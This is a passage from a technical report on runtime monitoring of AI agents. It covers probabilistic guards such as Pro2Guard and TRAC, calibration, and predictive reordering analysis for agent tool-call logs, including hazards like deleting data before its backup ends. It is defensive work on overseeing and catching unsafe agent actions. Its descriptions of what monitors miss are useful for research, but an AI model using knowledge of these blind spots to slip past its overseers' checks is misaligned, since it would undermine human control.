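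Of the 357 real runs, 171 ended without a violation. The researchers accept that agents stop when they finish their tasks, and they recommend using the probability over a limited number of steps instead. But even that figure assumes the agent takes all those steps.

Adding a "finished" state considerably lowers the estimated probability of a violation. Suppose an exposed run has a 0.1 chance of violation at each step, as before, and a 0.3 chance of finishing. The probability of ever reaching a violation is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% instead of 100%, and the probability of reaching one within three steps is 19.6% instead of 27.1%.

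### A chain that includes the end of the task

*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a run is to reach an unsafe state. It describes each moment of a run by a list of yes-or-no facts and counts the moves between the resulting states in recorded runs. It adds a small constant to the count for each possible move so that none has probability zero. A standard program for checking probabilistic models then calculates the likelihood from these counts.

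In the paper's main example, a household robot must not switch on a microwave with a fork inside. The estimated probability that it will do so is 0.04 at the start of a run and rises to 0.34 once the robot has put the fork in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.05, the guard intervenes two steps before the unsafe state. If finished runs were graded by their worst state, a run in which the robot put the fork in and then took it out again would score 0.34, even though it caused no harm.

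Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also calculate how much data an estimate needs. In an example with ten states, keeping the error below 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,087 observed moves out of one of the states. By the same formula, an error below 0.001 would take about 2.4 million. The guarantee holds only if the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. Operators can therefore expect rough grades for common hazards, but not estimates as fine as the NRC's one in a million.

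In tests on simulated household robots, AgentSpec, the rule-based guard described earlier, could either stop the robot or ask the model to reconsider.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop above a probability of 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop above 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop above 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Ask the model to reconsider above 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

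At the lowest threshold, the guard prevented 93.6% of the unsafe runs, but the robots completed only about a sixth as many tasks as without it. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, AgentSpec did better on both measures. The 80.4% task completion that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues highlight is a share of the tasks completed without a guard (47.74 ÷ 59.38), not of all tasks.

They also report that the method predicted every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios at a threshold of 0.3, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, it predicted the violation in only one of the seven. In the one scenario for which they list the states, the estimated probability of a collision was at least 41.58% whenever the car was under way or waiting, so a threshold of 0.3 would raise an alarm from the start of every drive in that scenario, safe or not. They give no false alarm rate for the driving results.

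Neither test involved tool calls in office software. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues left out benchmarks such as AgentDojo because their fixed goals and predictable tools make runs less random than in driving or household work. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about logs like the airline's.

### Sampling possible continuations

A Markov chain reduces everything the agent has read and done to one state. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a system that keeps more of the history. One component labels relevant events in the agent's inputs and outputs, and a program tracks whether a temporal logic rule still holds. A predictor then uses sampling to estimate the risk that the agent will break the rule later. Another component can change the agent's input or replace its output before that happens. Alamdari and colleagues report that these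 additions significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance.

Sampling means producing many continuations from the same point and counting how many break the rule. For the booking run, an operator could restart the agent after it read the refund rules and count how often it cancels without opening the booking record. If it did so in 30 of 200 continuations, the estimated chance of breaking the rule from that point would be 15%. This requires restarting the agent from a logged point, which isn't always possible.

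Sampling needs no hand-made states, but it takes many continuations to detect rare violations. If the true probability of a violation is 1%, the operator needs about 300 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling also estimates only the probability of breaking a rule, so the operator needs other data to estimate the probability of harm. For example, if 15% of continuations skip the check, 5% of customers are wrong about the date and the audit misses 40% of wrong refunds, the probability of a lasting loss is 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.3%.

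The 2% calculated earlier is the risk once the agent has skipped the check. The 0.3% is lower because it is measured from before the skip, so it also allows for the chance that the agent wouldn't have skipped the check. A reviewer can compare grades across runs only if they all use the same starting point.

### Testing the probabilities against what happened next

A probability is calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. To test the three-state chain, an operator could collect 200 runs at the moment they became exposed, let them continue for three steps, and count how many end in violation. The chain predicts about 54, and if it is calibrated, the count would usually fall between 42 and 66. If only 20 runs ended in violation, the grades would be far too high.

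The test needs runs that were free to continue. If a guard stopped the agent, nobody knows what would have happened next, and leaving those runs out would remove many of the most dangerous ones. An operator can use logs from before the guard went live, or let the agents continue in a sandbox. Someone also has to judge the outcomes without using the monitor's own states. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that their chain predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time, but this doesn't test whether its probabilities of violation are right.

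Grades can rank runs correctly without being calibrated probabilities. If every grade is twice as high as it should be, the reviewer still reads the runs in the right order. Calibration matters when the operator uses a grade to decide whether a fix is worth making, or compares grades from two different chains.

Evidence accumulates slowly when accidents are rare. The NRC lists 49 significant precursors to nuclear accidents between 1973 and 2002, and their estimated probabilities of core damage add up to about 1.0. None of the 49 damaged a core. If the estimates were correct, there would be about a 30% chance of that result, so the record is consistent with them, but it is also consistent with much lower ones. The list omits Three Mile Island because that event did damage the core. Agent operators can gather evidence faster because they can repeat a run hundreds of times at little cost.

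### Do near misses forecast accidents?

Grades for individual runs would be more useful if an operator could also predict accidents from the number of near misses. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, reported that for every accident with a major injury, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers still quote this ratio, and many companies took it to mean that reducing small incidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

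Later safety researchers disputed this. Heinrich's records are lost, so nobody can check the figures. Serious accidents also often have different causes from minor ones, so a company can prevent many cut fingers without making an explosion less likely. Defenders reply that near misses are still useful warnings when they share a cause with the accident, even if no single ratio holds everywhere. The two positions are compatible if the operator counts each kind of near miss separately.

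The nuclear figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio. Sattison reports 169 precursors for the eleven years from 1969 to 1979 and 58 for the next two years. The number per year didn't fall, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and failures that were less closely linked. But both frequencies are estimated from the precursors themselves, so they can't prove that precursors forecast accidents.

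Sattison also warns against inferring long-term trends from the program's reports, because the selection criteria and the risk models kept changing. The same problem would arise with agents, because a better detector would find more near misses even if the agents hadn't changed.

For agents, the ratio probably varies greatly between hazards. The hazard in the rebuilt Replit accident caused harm in about half of the sessions, whereas a skipped availability lookup may never cause any. A combined count would not predict how often either one causes harm. Sattison recommends ranking categories of precursors by both frequency and risk, and an operator could do the same with skipped lookups, missing approvals and payments to unknown accounts.

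The operator could test whether near misses in a category predict accidents by comparing the near misses in one period with accidents of the same kind in the next, using the same detector throughout. But if the operator fixes the cause of a near miss, fewer accidents follow, and the forecast looks too high even if it would have been right without the fix.

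## Which other orders of the logged events were possible?

Estimating the probability of harm takes many recorded runs. In predictive analysis, the analyst takes a single harmless run and works out whether the same events could have occurred in a harmful order. Computer scientists developed the method for concurrent programs, in which several threads (sequences of instructions) run at the same time and share memory. The timing of the threads varies, so a program can behave differently between runs on the same input, and years of testing can miss a bug that appears only when events occur in a rare order.

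*Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2024) gives an example based on the Java project antlrworks. One thread resets a player by clearing a list and setting a counter to 0. Another thread adds an entry to the list and sets the counter to 5. In the logged run, the reset finished before the other thread began, and the data stayed consistent. If the two had overlapped, the list could have ended up empty with the counter at 5.

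### One log with two possible histories

The backup mentioned at the start works the same way. An agent backs up a folder and deletes the original, and the log contains these lines:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:15:01 | backup starts |
| 09:15:40 | backup ends |
| 09:15:42 | deletion starts |

The user lost nothing, but there are two ways this could have come about:

- **Issued together:** The agent sent both calls in one message at 09:15:00. Two services handled them in parallel, and the deletion service happened to be busy for 42 seconds.
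- **Issued after the report:** The agent sent only the backup call at 09:15:00. It read the report of success at 09:15:41 and then sent the deletion call.

To tell them apart, the analyst needs the happens-before relation. One event happens before another if it had to occur first. Here, the agent and each service carry out their own events in a fixed order, and no one can receive a message before it is sent. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A also happens before C. The arrows below show the relation for each history.

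Issued together:

```
                         ┌──> backup starts ──> backup ends
agent sends both calls ──┤
                         └──> deletion starts
```

Issued after the report:

```
agent sends backup call ──> backup starts ──> backup ends
    ──> agent reads report and sends deletion call ──> deletion starts
```

This is called a partial order because it can leave some pairs of events unordered. Any sequence that respects all the arrows is permitted. If the agent issued the calls together, there are three:

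1. agent sends both calls, backup starts, backup ends, deletion starts (the logged order)
2. agent sends both calls, backup starts, deletion starts, backup ends
3. agent sends both calls, deletion starts, backup starts, backup ends

The hazard pattern is "the deletion starts before the backup ends". Two of the three sequences match it, so the run was a near miss. The chance of losing the folder was not necessarily two in three, because the sequences may not be equally likely. If the agent waited for the report, only the logged order was possible, and the run was sound.

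### Swapping independent events

In the 1980s, Antoni Mazurkiewicz described the same set of sequences in terms of swaps. Two events are independent if they can change places whenever they are next to each other without affecting what the program does. Otherwise they are dependent. If *a* and *b* are independent, then for any events *u* before them and *v* after them,

*u a b v* ≡ *u b a v*.

Two sequences are equivalent if a series of such swaps turns one into the other. If the agent issued both calls together, swapping "backup ends" with "deletion starts" in the logged order gives sequence 2, and then swapping "backup starts" with "deletion starts" gives sequence 3. Ang and Mathur recall the general result that swapping produces exactly the sequences that the partial order permits. Mazurkiewicz called the whole set of equivalent sequences a trace, but in this report a trace is the log of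 one run.

Let σ be the logged sequence, [σ] the set of sequences equivalent to it, and L the set of all sequences that match the hazard pattern. The analyst then has to decide whether

[σ] ∩ L ≠ ∅,

or in words, whether at least one equivalent sequence is hazardous. An ordinary monitor only checks whether σ itself is in L.

Swapping doesn't always find every feasible reordering, meaning every other order that the same system could have produced. For programs with threads, Ang and Mathur use a broader definition with four conditions:

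- The reordering contains only logged events, though it may leave some out.
- It obeys the rules of the programming language. For example, two threads never hold the same lock at once.
- Each thread performs its events in the logged order, starting from its first event, but may stop early.
- Each read gets its value from the same write as in the log.

The last condition ensures that the program takes the same branches as before, so any program that produced the log could also have produced the reordering.

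### Deciding the case with vector clocks

Listing every possible order is impractical for longer logs, because just twenty independent events have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Vector clocks let a program decide whether one event happens before another without listing the orders.

A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each process. In the example, the processes are the agent, the backup service and the deletion service, in that order. At each event, a process adds one to its own counter. It attaches its clock to every message it sends. The receiver raises each of its counters to the sender's value if that is higher, then adds one to its own counter.

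| Event | Issued together | Issued after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the backup call | (1, 0, 0), with the deletion call | (1, 0, 0) |
| Backup starts | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Backup ends | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Agent reads the report and sends the deletion call | – | (2, 2, 0) |
| Deletion starts | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |

One event happens before another exactly when none of its counters is higher than the other's. If the agent waited, the backup's clock, (1, 2, 0), is no higher than the deletion's, (2, 2, 1), in any position, so the backup had to end before the deletion could start. If the agent issued the calls together, the clocks are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each is higher in one position, so either event could have come first.

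The times in the log don't distinguish the two histories, since the deletion started two seconds after the backup ended in both. The log has to record which message each call came from and what the agent had already read when it sent that message. The twelve log fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose don't include this information.

### How the dependences determine the errors

The analyst supplies the dependences, and mistakes in them lead to wrong verdicts:

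| What the agent did | Analysis makes the deletion depend on the backup's end | Analysis leaves this dependence out |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the report | no alarm, correctly | false alarm |
| Issued both calls together | missed near miss | alarm, correctly |

An analysis is sound if every reordering it includes was feasible, and complete if it includes every feasible reordering. Leaving out a real dependence makes it unsound, because it then includes impossible orders and may raise false alarms. Spurious dependences rule out feasible orders, so the analysis is incomplete and may miss hazards. For example, a monitor that treats every log line as dependent on the one before is sound, but it allows only the logged order and so can't predict hazards in any other.

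Analysts can easily misjudge which orders of an agent's calls were possible. Some software runs the calls in a message one after another, even though the agent sent them together. The reverse order was then impossible, and an analyst who doesn't know this will raise a false alarm. An analyst who assumes that the agent read every result before its next call will treat the order as fixed and overlook a near miss. *Efficient Scalable Thread-Safety-Violation Detection* (Li, Lu et al., 2019) describes the same problem at Microsoft, where thousands of teams coordinate their threads through so many different libraries, system calls and shared variables that it is hard for a tool to recognise them all.

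The backup reads files in the folder that the deletion removes. Analysts of concurrent programs normally treat such conflicting operations as dependent, because a backup that encounters a missing file may fail, and the events logged after that point might never occur. But if the analyst treats the whole backup and the whole deletion as dependent, only their logged order remains possible, and the analysis misses the hazard.

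Ang and Mathur avoid this in the antlrworks example by keeping the conflicting writes in their logged order and applying the pattern to the start of each call. As they point out, the reordering they find is therefore still harmless. But the two calls overlap in it, which suggests that the harmful order is possible too. The backup pattern likewise uses the start of the deletion, before it removes any files. An alarm then means that the two operations could have overlapped, and someone still has to confirm that the overlap would have caused damage.

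### Why the general problem is intractable

Searching all feasible reorderings is too slow in general, even for a data race, one of the simplest hazards. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing enforces an order between the accesses. Ang and Mathur cite a 2020 proof by Mathur and colleagues that predicting data races over all feasible reorderings is NP-hard, so every known algorithm for it can take exponentially longer as the input grows.

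Much of the difficulty comes from requiring each read to get its value from the same write as in the log. Any other write to that location must come before the original write or after the read. A long log contains many such choices, and each one can rule out others.

Mazurkiewicz equivalence removes these choices because it keeps all conflicting operations in their logged order. A program can then predict data races in a single pass over the log. However, the analysis is incomplete because some feasible reorderings change the order of conflicting operations.

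More complicated hazards take longer even under this restriction. In 1989, Bertoni, Mauri and Sabadini published an algorithm that works for any hazard a finite automaton can recognise. It goes through every combination of how far each thread could have got, and records which states the automaton could be in at that point. For *n* events, it takes time proportional to

*n*^α,

where α is the largest number of event types that are all independent of one another, usually the number of threads. With three threads of 1,000 events each, there are about a billion combinations.

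Ang and Mathur prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for all such hazards, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. This widely believed conjecture states that, in the worst case, checking whether a logical formula can be true takes about as long as trying every assignment. Their proof starts from a problem known to be hard under this conjecture, which is to pick one vector from each of several lists of zero-one vectors so that every position has a zero in at least one chosen vector. They turn each list into a thread and each zero into an event, and define a hazard that occurs only if the chosen vectors meet this condition. A much faster monitor would therefore solve the vector problem faster than is possible if the conjecture is true.

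### Patterns that take one pass

Most hazards don't need the full power of a finite automaton. Researchers who test concurrent software have observed that many bugs depend on the order of only a few events. Ang and Mathur therefore define a pattern language as the set of all sequences that contain certain events *a*₁, …, *a*_d in that order, with anything in between:

Σ\* *a*₁ Σ\* *a*₂ Σ\* … Σ\* *a*_d Σ\*.

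Σ\* stands for any sequence of events, including the empty sequence. The backup hazard has *d* = 2, with "deletion starts" as *a*₁ and "backup ends" as *a*₂. A generalised pattern language combines several such patterns with "or".

For these languages, Ang and Mathur's algorithm reads the log once, takes time proportional to its length and needs a fixed amount of memory. Two results make this possible. The first is that a program can check the chosen events in pairs instead of testing the whole arrangement at once. The events can be arranged in the pattern's order if none of them happens before another that the pattern puts ahead of it.

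The second result limits how many partial matches the program must store. If a hundred backups in the log each match part of a pattern, the program can keep only the most recent partial match of each kind, because if any earlier one of that kind can lead to a full match, so can the most recent. The number of kinds depends only on the number of events in the pattern, *d*, and is at most 1! + 2! + … + *d*!, which is 9 for three events and 153 for five.

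In the backup log, the program stores the vector clock of "backup ends" when it reaches that event. Two seconds later in the log, it reaches "deletion starts" and compares the two clocks. If the agent issued both calls together, the clocks don't order "backup ends" before "deletion starts". The deletion could therefore have started before the backup ended, so the program raises an alarm.

Pattern languages can't express the absence of an event, which limits their use for the temporal rules described earlier. A rule that requires approval before every deletion is violated when a deletion has no earlier approval, which no pattern can express in general. If the log contains exactly one approval for the folder, the analyst can search for "deletion, then approval" instead. If it contains several, that pattern could raise a false alarm by matching a later approval that the user gave for another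 purpose.

### Results on Java programs

Ang and Mathur implemented the algorithm as a tool called PatternTrack. They ran multi-threaded tests from five Java projects and made sure that none of the logged runs contained a violation. PatternTrack predicted a violation in each project:

| Project | Events | Threads | Predicted violation | PatternTrack | 1989 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logstash-logback-encoder | 587 | 3 | writing to a buffer after closing it | 23 ms | 64 ms |
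| antlrworks | 1,027 | 3 | overlapping the reset with another update | 76 ms | 379 ms |
| exp4j | 1,420 | 3 | changing a collection during a bulk addition | 56 ms | 171 ms |
| jfreechart | 2,753 | 3 | changing a list while stepping through it | 63 ms | 683 ms |
| zmq-appender | 10,742 | 8 | changing a lookup table while stepping through it | 168 ms | out of memory |

The jfreechart violation is a real bug that can crash the program when one thread adds a subtitle while another looks for the legend. The logstash case is less clear, because the project's author had already said the class wasn't safe for use by several threads. The study reports the tool's five successes but not how many harmful orders it missed, so the detection rate is unknown.

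To measure speed, Ang and Mathur used 33 logs with between 1,000 and 739 million events. They searched for randomly generated patterns, so these tests don't measure hazard detection. For patterns of three events, PatternTrack took 30 to 35 seconds per log on average. With every pattern, the 1989 algorithm failed on at least 22 of the 33 logs because it ran out of its 256 GB of memory or exceeded the three-hour limit.

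Agent runs are usually much shorter. The runs in Dhodapkar and Pishori's dataset had at most 25 steps, and either algorithm could handle a log of that size if only a few services worked in parallel. PatternTrack's speed would matter more to an operator searching the combined logs of many agents that share files.

### Strong trace prefixes

Locks can make two events look ordered when they weren't. Suppose the agent issued both calls together, and each service also writes a line to a shared audit file. A lock ensures that only one of them writes at a time. The backup service writes its line after the backup ends, and the deletion service writes its line before the deletion starts. The logged order is:

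1. backup ends
2. backup service takes the lock, writes its line and releases the lock
3. deletion service takes the lock, writes its line and releases the lock
4. deletion starts

Under Mazurkiewicz equivalence, operations on the same lock are dependent, so each of these events happens before the next. The analysis therefore fails to detect the near miss, even though the deletion service could have taken the lock first. Removing the dependence between lock operations would cause false alarms, because the analysis would then include orders in which both services hold the lock at once.

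In *Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes*, Ang and Mathur (2024) distinguish strong dependences between events from weak ones to determine which reorderings were possible. If an event strongly depends on an earlier one, any reordering that includes it must also include the earlier event before it. A weak dependence fixes the order of two events only if the reordering includes both. Steps within one thread are strongly dependent, while lock operations by different threads are weakly dependent.

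The analysis can therefore leave out the backup service's line in the audit file and consider a run that stops just before that line is written. That leaves the end of the backup and the deletion service's two steps, and the backup does not have to end first. The order "deletion service writes its line, deletion starts, backup ends" is therefore possible, and it matches the hazard pattern. Ang and Mathur call such a shortened reordering a strong trace prefix.

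The same idea makes deadlocks predictable. In a deadlock, two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, so neither can continue. In a harmless log, one thread takes and releases both locks before the other begins. Mazurkiewicz equivalence can't reveal the danger, because in every reordering it allows, the first thread must release each lock before the other takes it. With strong trace prefixes, the analysis can stop each thread after it takes its first lock.

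Ang and Mathur prove that strong trace prefixes remain sound as long as the analysis also rejects any sequence in which two threads hold the same lock at the same time. A program that can check a hazard with a fixed amount of memory under Mazurkiewicz equivalence can also do so with strong trace prefixes, but that fixed amount may be exponentially larger. It can instead try the possible prefixes one by one, which multiplies the running time by up to *n* raised to the largest number of event types with no strong dependence between them. Ang and Mathur report that tests on logs of real software confirmed the gain in predictive power.

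A further extension also allows reads and writes by different threads to change order, provided that each read still gets its value from the same write. It covers more of the feasible reorderings, but not all of them.

### Provoking the other order

An analyst who can rerun the software doesn't need to know all the dependences. TSVD, a testing tool that Li and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to make the harmful order happen. It looks for thread-safety violations, in which two threads use a data structure at the same time in a way its rules forbid. For example, one thread might add to a dictionary while another searches it.

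TSVD uses the term "near miss" for two calls that come close together in time. They must come from different threads, use the same object within 100 milliseconds of each other, and include at least one write. Such a pair isn't necessarily hazardous, because a lock may keep the calls apart. The tool then tests the pair:

1. When a thread next reaches one of the two calls, TSVD pauses it for 100 milliseconds.
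2. If another thread makes a conflicting call on the same object during the pause, TSVD reports a violation.
3. If another thread is held up for at least half as long as the pause, TSVD infers that its next call probably had to wait for the paused one, and stops testing that pair.
4. If neither happens, TSVD becomes less likely to pause at that place again.

Every TSVD report is correct in that the two calls did collide. Li and colleagues ran TSVD and variants of it on about 43,000 software modules and found 1,134 bugs, 1,009 of them with TSVD itself. Four product teams confirmed all 80 bugs in their own software and classed 38 as high priority, meaning they could have caused an outage for customers.

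The researchers also compared four ways of choosing where to pause, using 1,000 modules and two test runs each:

| Tool | Where it pauses | Bugs found | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSVD | at calls that came close in time | 53 | 33% |
| TSVD with vector clocks | at conflicting calls that neither clock puts first | 41 | 310% |
| DataCollider | at randomly chosen places in the code | 25 | 378% |
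| DynamicRandom | at random moments | 13 | 178% |

Vector clocks did worse than timing here because the tool missed real dependences and added false ones, and because computing the clocks slowed the programs enough to disturb the tests. These are practical reasons not to rely on vector clocks when software coordinates its threads in many ways. They apply less to an agent whose calls all pass through one program that can record them.

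However, relying on timing misses many bugs. After 50 runs each, the four tools had found 79 different bugs between them. TSVD had missed 26 of these in its first two runs. In 19 cases, the two calls rarely came close together. In five, the pause was too short, and in two, TSVD wrongly inferred that one call had to wait for the other. TSVD may have missed more than 26, because the count excludes any bugs that all four tools missed.

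The backup wouldn't count as a near miss by TSVD's rule, because two seconds passed before the deletion started. TSVD also checks only data in memory, whereas agents mostly damage files and databases. Li and colleagues cite a study of incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which about half of the timing bugs involved stored data. *Waffle*, by Stoica, Lu and colleagues, uses deliberate delays to find memory-ordering bugs, such as using an object after another thread has disposed of it. These bugs are closer to a backup that reads a folder after its deletion.

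An operator could adapt the method to the backup by repeating the task in a sandbox with a copy of the folder and delaying the backup by ten minutes. If the deletion runs before the backup, nothing forces it to wait. If the deletion also starts ten minutes later, something probably makes it wait for the backup, even if the log has no record of it.

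## Does reordering analysis hold for agents that react to what they read?

An agent chooses each call after reading the results of earlier ones. If a different order of events had changed one of those results, the agent might have made different calls from then on, and the rest of the log would no longer describe what could have happened. Suppose an agent finds a folder empty and deletes it. An analyst can't simply move the deletion to a time when the folder held files, because an agent that had seen the files might not have deleted the folder.

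Ordinary programs pose the same problem, which is why Ang and Mathur require each read to get its value from the same write as in the log. This requirement rules out more reorderings for agents than for ordinary programs. A thread usually reads a few variables, and a programmer can inspect the code to see whether a changed value would affect the next step. A language model receives the whole conversation so far, including every earlier result, and nobody can reliably tell which results led to the next call.

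### Which reorderings remain valid

A model draws its response from a probability distribution, P(response | *c*), where *c* is the complete input it receives before responding. If a reordering leaves *c* unchanged, the distribution is also unchanged. Even if the model is not deterministic, the logged response has a probability above zero because the model produced it, so the reordered run is possible at least up to that response. Once a result in *c* differs, however, the log is not enough to determine what the model would have written.

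Three kinds of events can change places without altering what the agent has read:

- **Parallel calls issued in one turn.** A turn is one response by the model together with the calls it contains. The agent chose all of these calls before it read any of their results.
- **Events of different agents.** Two agents that haven't exchanged messages or used the same data can work in either order.
- **Outside changes.** A customer, an employee or another program can change a record at any time while the agent is working.

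In each case, the prediction is good only up to the first read whose value would differ. In an invented log, an agent lists a folder at 10:00:05, finds it empty and deletes it at 10:00:40. At 10:01:10, a colleague saves a report there, and the colleague's program creates the folder again. Nobody loses anything, but the colleague could have saved the report earlier:

| When the colleague saves the report | What the agent reads | What follows |
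|---|---|---|
| After the deletion (as logged) | an empty folder | the report survives |
| Between the listing and the deletion | an empty folder | the agent sends the same deletion, and the report is lost |
| Before the listing | a folder with one file | unknown, because the agent might not delete it |

If nothing forced the colleague to wait, the second row is a feasible reordering and the run was a near miss. The report might also be lost in the third row, but we can't tell from the log.

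Applying the condition strictly would stop the analysis almost at once, because many tool results contain a clock time or a serial number that changes with the order of the calls. An analyst has to ignore such differences and assume that the agent would have ignored them too.

Calls that an agent makes in different turns can't swap order, even if they involve unrelated files. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined six consecutive calls by a coding agent. Only four of the six had to run one after another, judging by the files and processes they read and changed. But the agent wrote each later call after reading earlier results, so an ordinary runtime could not have started it sooner. An analyst who derives the happens-before relation from files alone would miss this dependence and raise false alarms.

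Some new runtimes start calls before the agent requests them. TomasuLLM predicts the agent's next calls and runs them in isolated copies of the workspace. It records the version of every file a call reads, and uses the result only if the agent later requests the same call and those files haven't changed. In one run, it discarded a syntax check because the agent had since edited the file. In logs from such a system, a call's start time can precede the agent's decision to make it, so an analyst needs to know which runtime produced the log.

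### Parallel calls in LangGraph

Calls issued in one turn are the simplest case. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, tested such calls in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Its standard tool-executing component starts all the calls of a turn at once. Khan gave agents a task with five steps that must happen in order: create a database, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index and open the service to live traffic.

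Khan calls it tool-effect reordering when an agent issues two or more writes in one order and they take effect in another. The results depended heavily on whether the model put several steps into one turn:

| Model | Turns tested | Turns with several calls | Effects out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4o mini, the effects were out of order in 4 of the 12 batches of two calls and in all 18 batches of five. In some runs, the test program opened the service to live traffic before the database existed. Khan then replaced the standard component with a sequencer, which waits for each call to finish before it starts the next. None of the 33 batches was out of order with the sequencer, so the upper 95% limit on the out-of-order rate is about 9%.

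The model outputs and the LangGraph component were real, but Khan simulated the tools with programmed delays. When all the delays were equal, the effects always occurred in the intended order. The rates therefore depend on the chosen delays and don't estimate how often reordering happens in deployed systems. The difference between small and large batches is still expected, because if delays were random and independent, two calls would finish in the intended order half the time and five calls only once in 120 attempts.

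LangGraph returns results in the order the agent issued the calls. The conversation history therefore showed the intended order in all 33 batches, although in 24 of them the calls had taken effect in a different order. A reviewer who reads only the transcript can't detect this. The log needs the time of each effect, preferably recorded by the service that carried it out.

A reviewer can also look for this hazard in runs where the effects happened to occur in the right order. Any turn with several mutating calls is a candidate if the runtime executes them in parallel. The reviewer still needs a pattern for the harmful order, because Khan's definition covers every change of order, even between two unrelated emails. The reviewer can also predict the outcome only up to the point where the agent reads the results. If opening the service failed because there was no database, the agent would read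 the error in its next turn and might repair the damage.

Turns with two or more calls seem to be uncommon in coding. They made up fewer than 10% of turns in the long runs that Yu and colleagues analysed. Those runs averaged 242 turns, so an average run could still have up to 24 such turns to check.

### Decisions based on outdated values

Khan divides each agent operation on shared data into three phases: reading values, generating a response, and writing. Generation takes seconds or even minutes, and in that time others can change the values the agent has read. In Khan's constructed example, a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While the agent drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The booking agent then reserves a flight for the 14th.

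Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when one agent reads a value, another agent writes a different one, and the first agent then completes its own write:

time of read < time of the other agent's write < time of own write.

Khan formally defines three other anomalies. One is the tool-effect reordering described above. A phantom tool occurs when an agent plans to use a tool that is removed before the call. A causal cascade occurs when an agent's result remains in place even though the system has cancelled an earlier operation that the result was based on.

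The detectors for these anomalies check only the logged order. In the example of the colleague's report, the stale-generation detector would not flag the deletion, because the report arrived after it. The detector would flag another kind of near miss, in which the change came during generation but happened to do no harm. To find near misses like the one in the example, an analyst has to search for writes that could have landed between the agent's read and its own write.

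Khan measured stale generation in three tasks, with 100 sessions each and agents built on GPT-4o:

| Task | How the agents share data | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | one agent finishes before the next begins | 1% |
| Triage | three agents with overlapping reads and writes | 35% |
| Edit and review | both agents read the document before either changes it | 100% |

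Khan says the tasks were designed to produce the two extremes. The extremes show that the detector can distinguish ways of sharing data, but they don't measure how often stale generation occurs in practice.

A second experiment used six scenarios modelled on public examples for agent developers. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in the scenario with a shared workspace. It occurred in none of the 500 sessions of the other five scenarios, whose agents didn't share data that could change. Stale generation therefore depends more on whether agents can overwrite data that others have read than on the number of agents.

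How a system refreshes data also matters. Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, gives each agent the current contents before every response, so Khan found no lasting stale reads there. But when four agents added steps to a shared plan at the same time, they overwrote each other's work and lost 18 of 24 additions. An operator who looks only for stale reads would miss these losses.

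### What the proofs establish

Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that every detector except the one for causal cascades raises an alarm exactly when a log matches the formal definition. Ordinary logs often don't record which operations the system cancelled, so the causal cascade detector looks for a value that no logged operation wrote. It therefore also raises an alarm when the value was there from the start.

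Khan's model assumes deterministic output, meaning an agent always gives the same response to the same input. Some workflow systems come close to this by recording each response and reusing it after a crash. The proofs don't need the assumption, because they concern values already in the log. According to Khan, it matters only for the further conclusion that an outdated value affected what the agent did. But even a deterministic agent can make the same decision after reading two different values, so that conclusion has to be tested.

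To test it, Khan gave agents the same prompt with the outdated value and with the fresh one, and counted how often the decision changed:

| Decision | Cases tested | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a priority (controlled task) | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Reviewing a document | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Resolving a support ticket | 33 | 18 (55%) |
| Writing a definition | 100 | 0 (0%) |

The reviewer's work depended on the document, but the editor could write the definition without it. The detector raised 143 alarms on the task these two agents shared. If an alarm counts as correct only when the outdated value affected the decision, 43 of them were correct, a precision of 30%. All the alarms matched the formal definition, so no proof about the detector could have revealed this low precision.

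A language model judged whether free-text answers differed, and a person agreed with it in 59 of 60 cases. A more serious problem is that an agent can change its decision by chance. Khan's definition of the effect assumes that two responses to the same value never differ, but they can when a model samples its output. Running each prompt twice with the outdated value would show how much of the change was due to chance. The editor's rate of 0% suggests that chance had little effect in that role, but the same may not be true of the engineer, whose rate was 55%.

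### What an agent knew when it decided

With several agents, even the logged order can mislead. Benedikt Bollig gives an example in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. One agent tests a software change, and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The times here are invented:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | the tester reports that the required tests passed |
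| 10:01 | the committer receives this report |
| 10:05 | a further test fails, and the tester sends a second report |
| 10:06 | the committer merges the change |
| 10:07 | the committer receives the second report |

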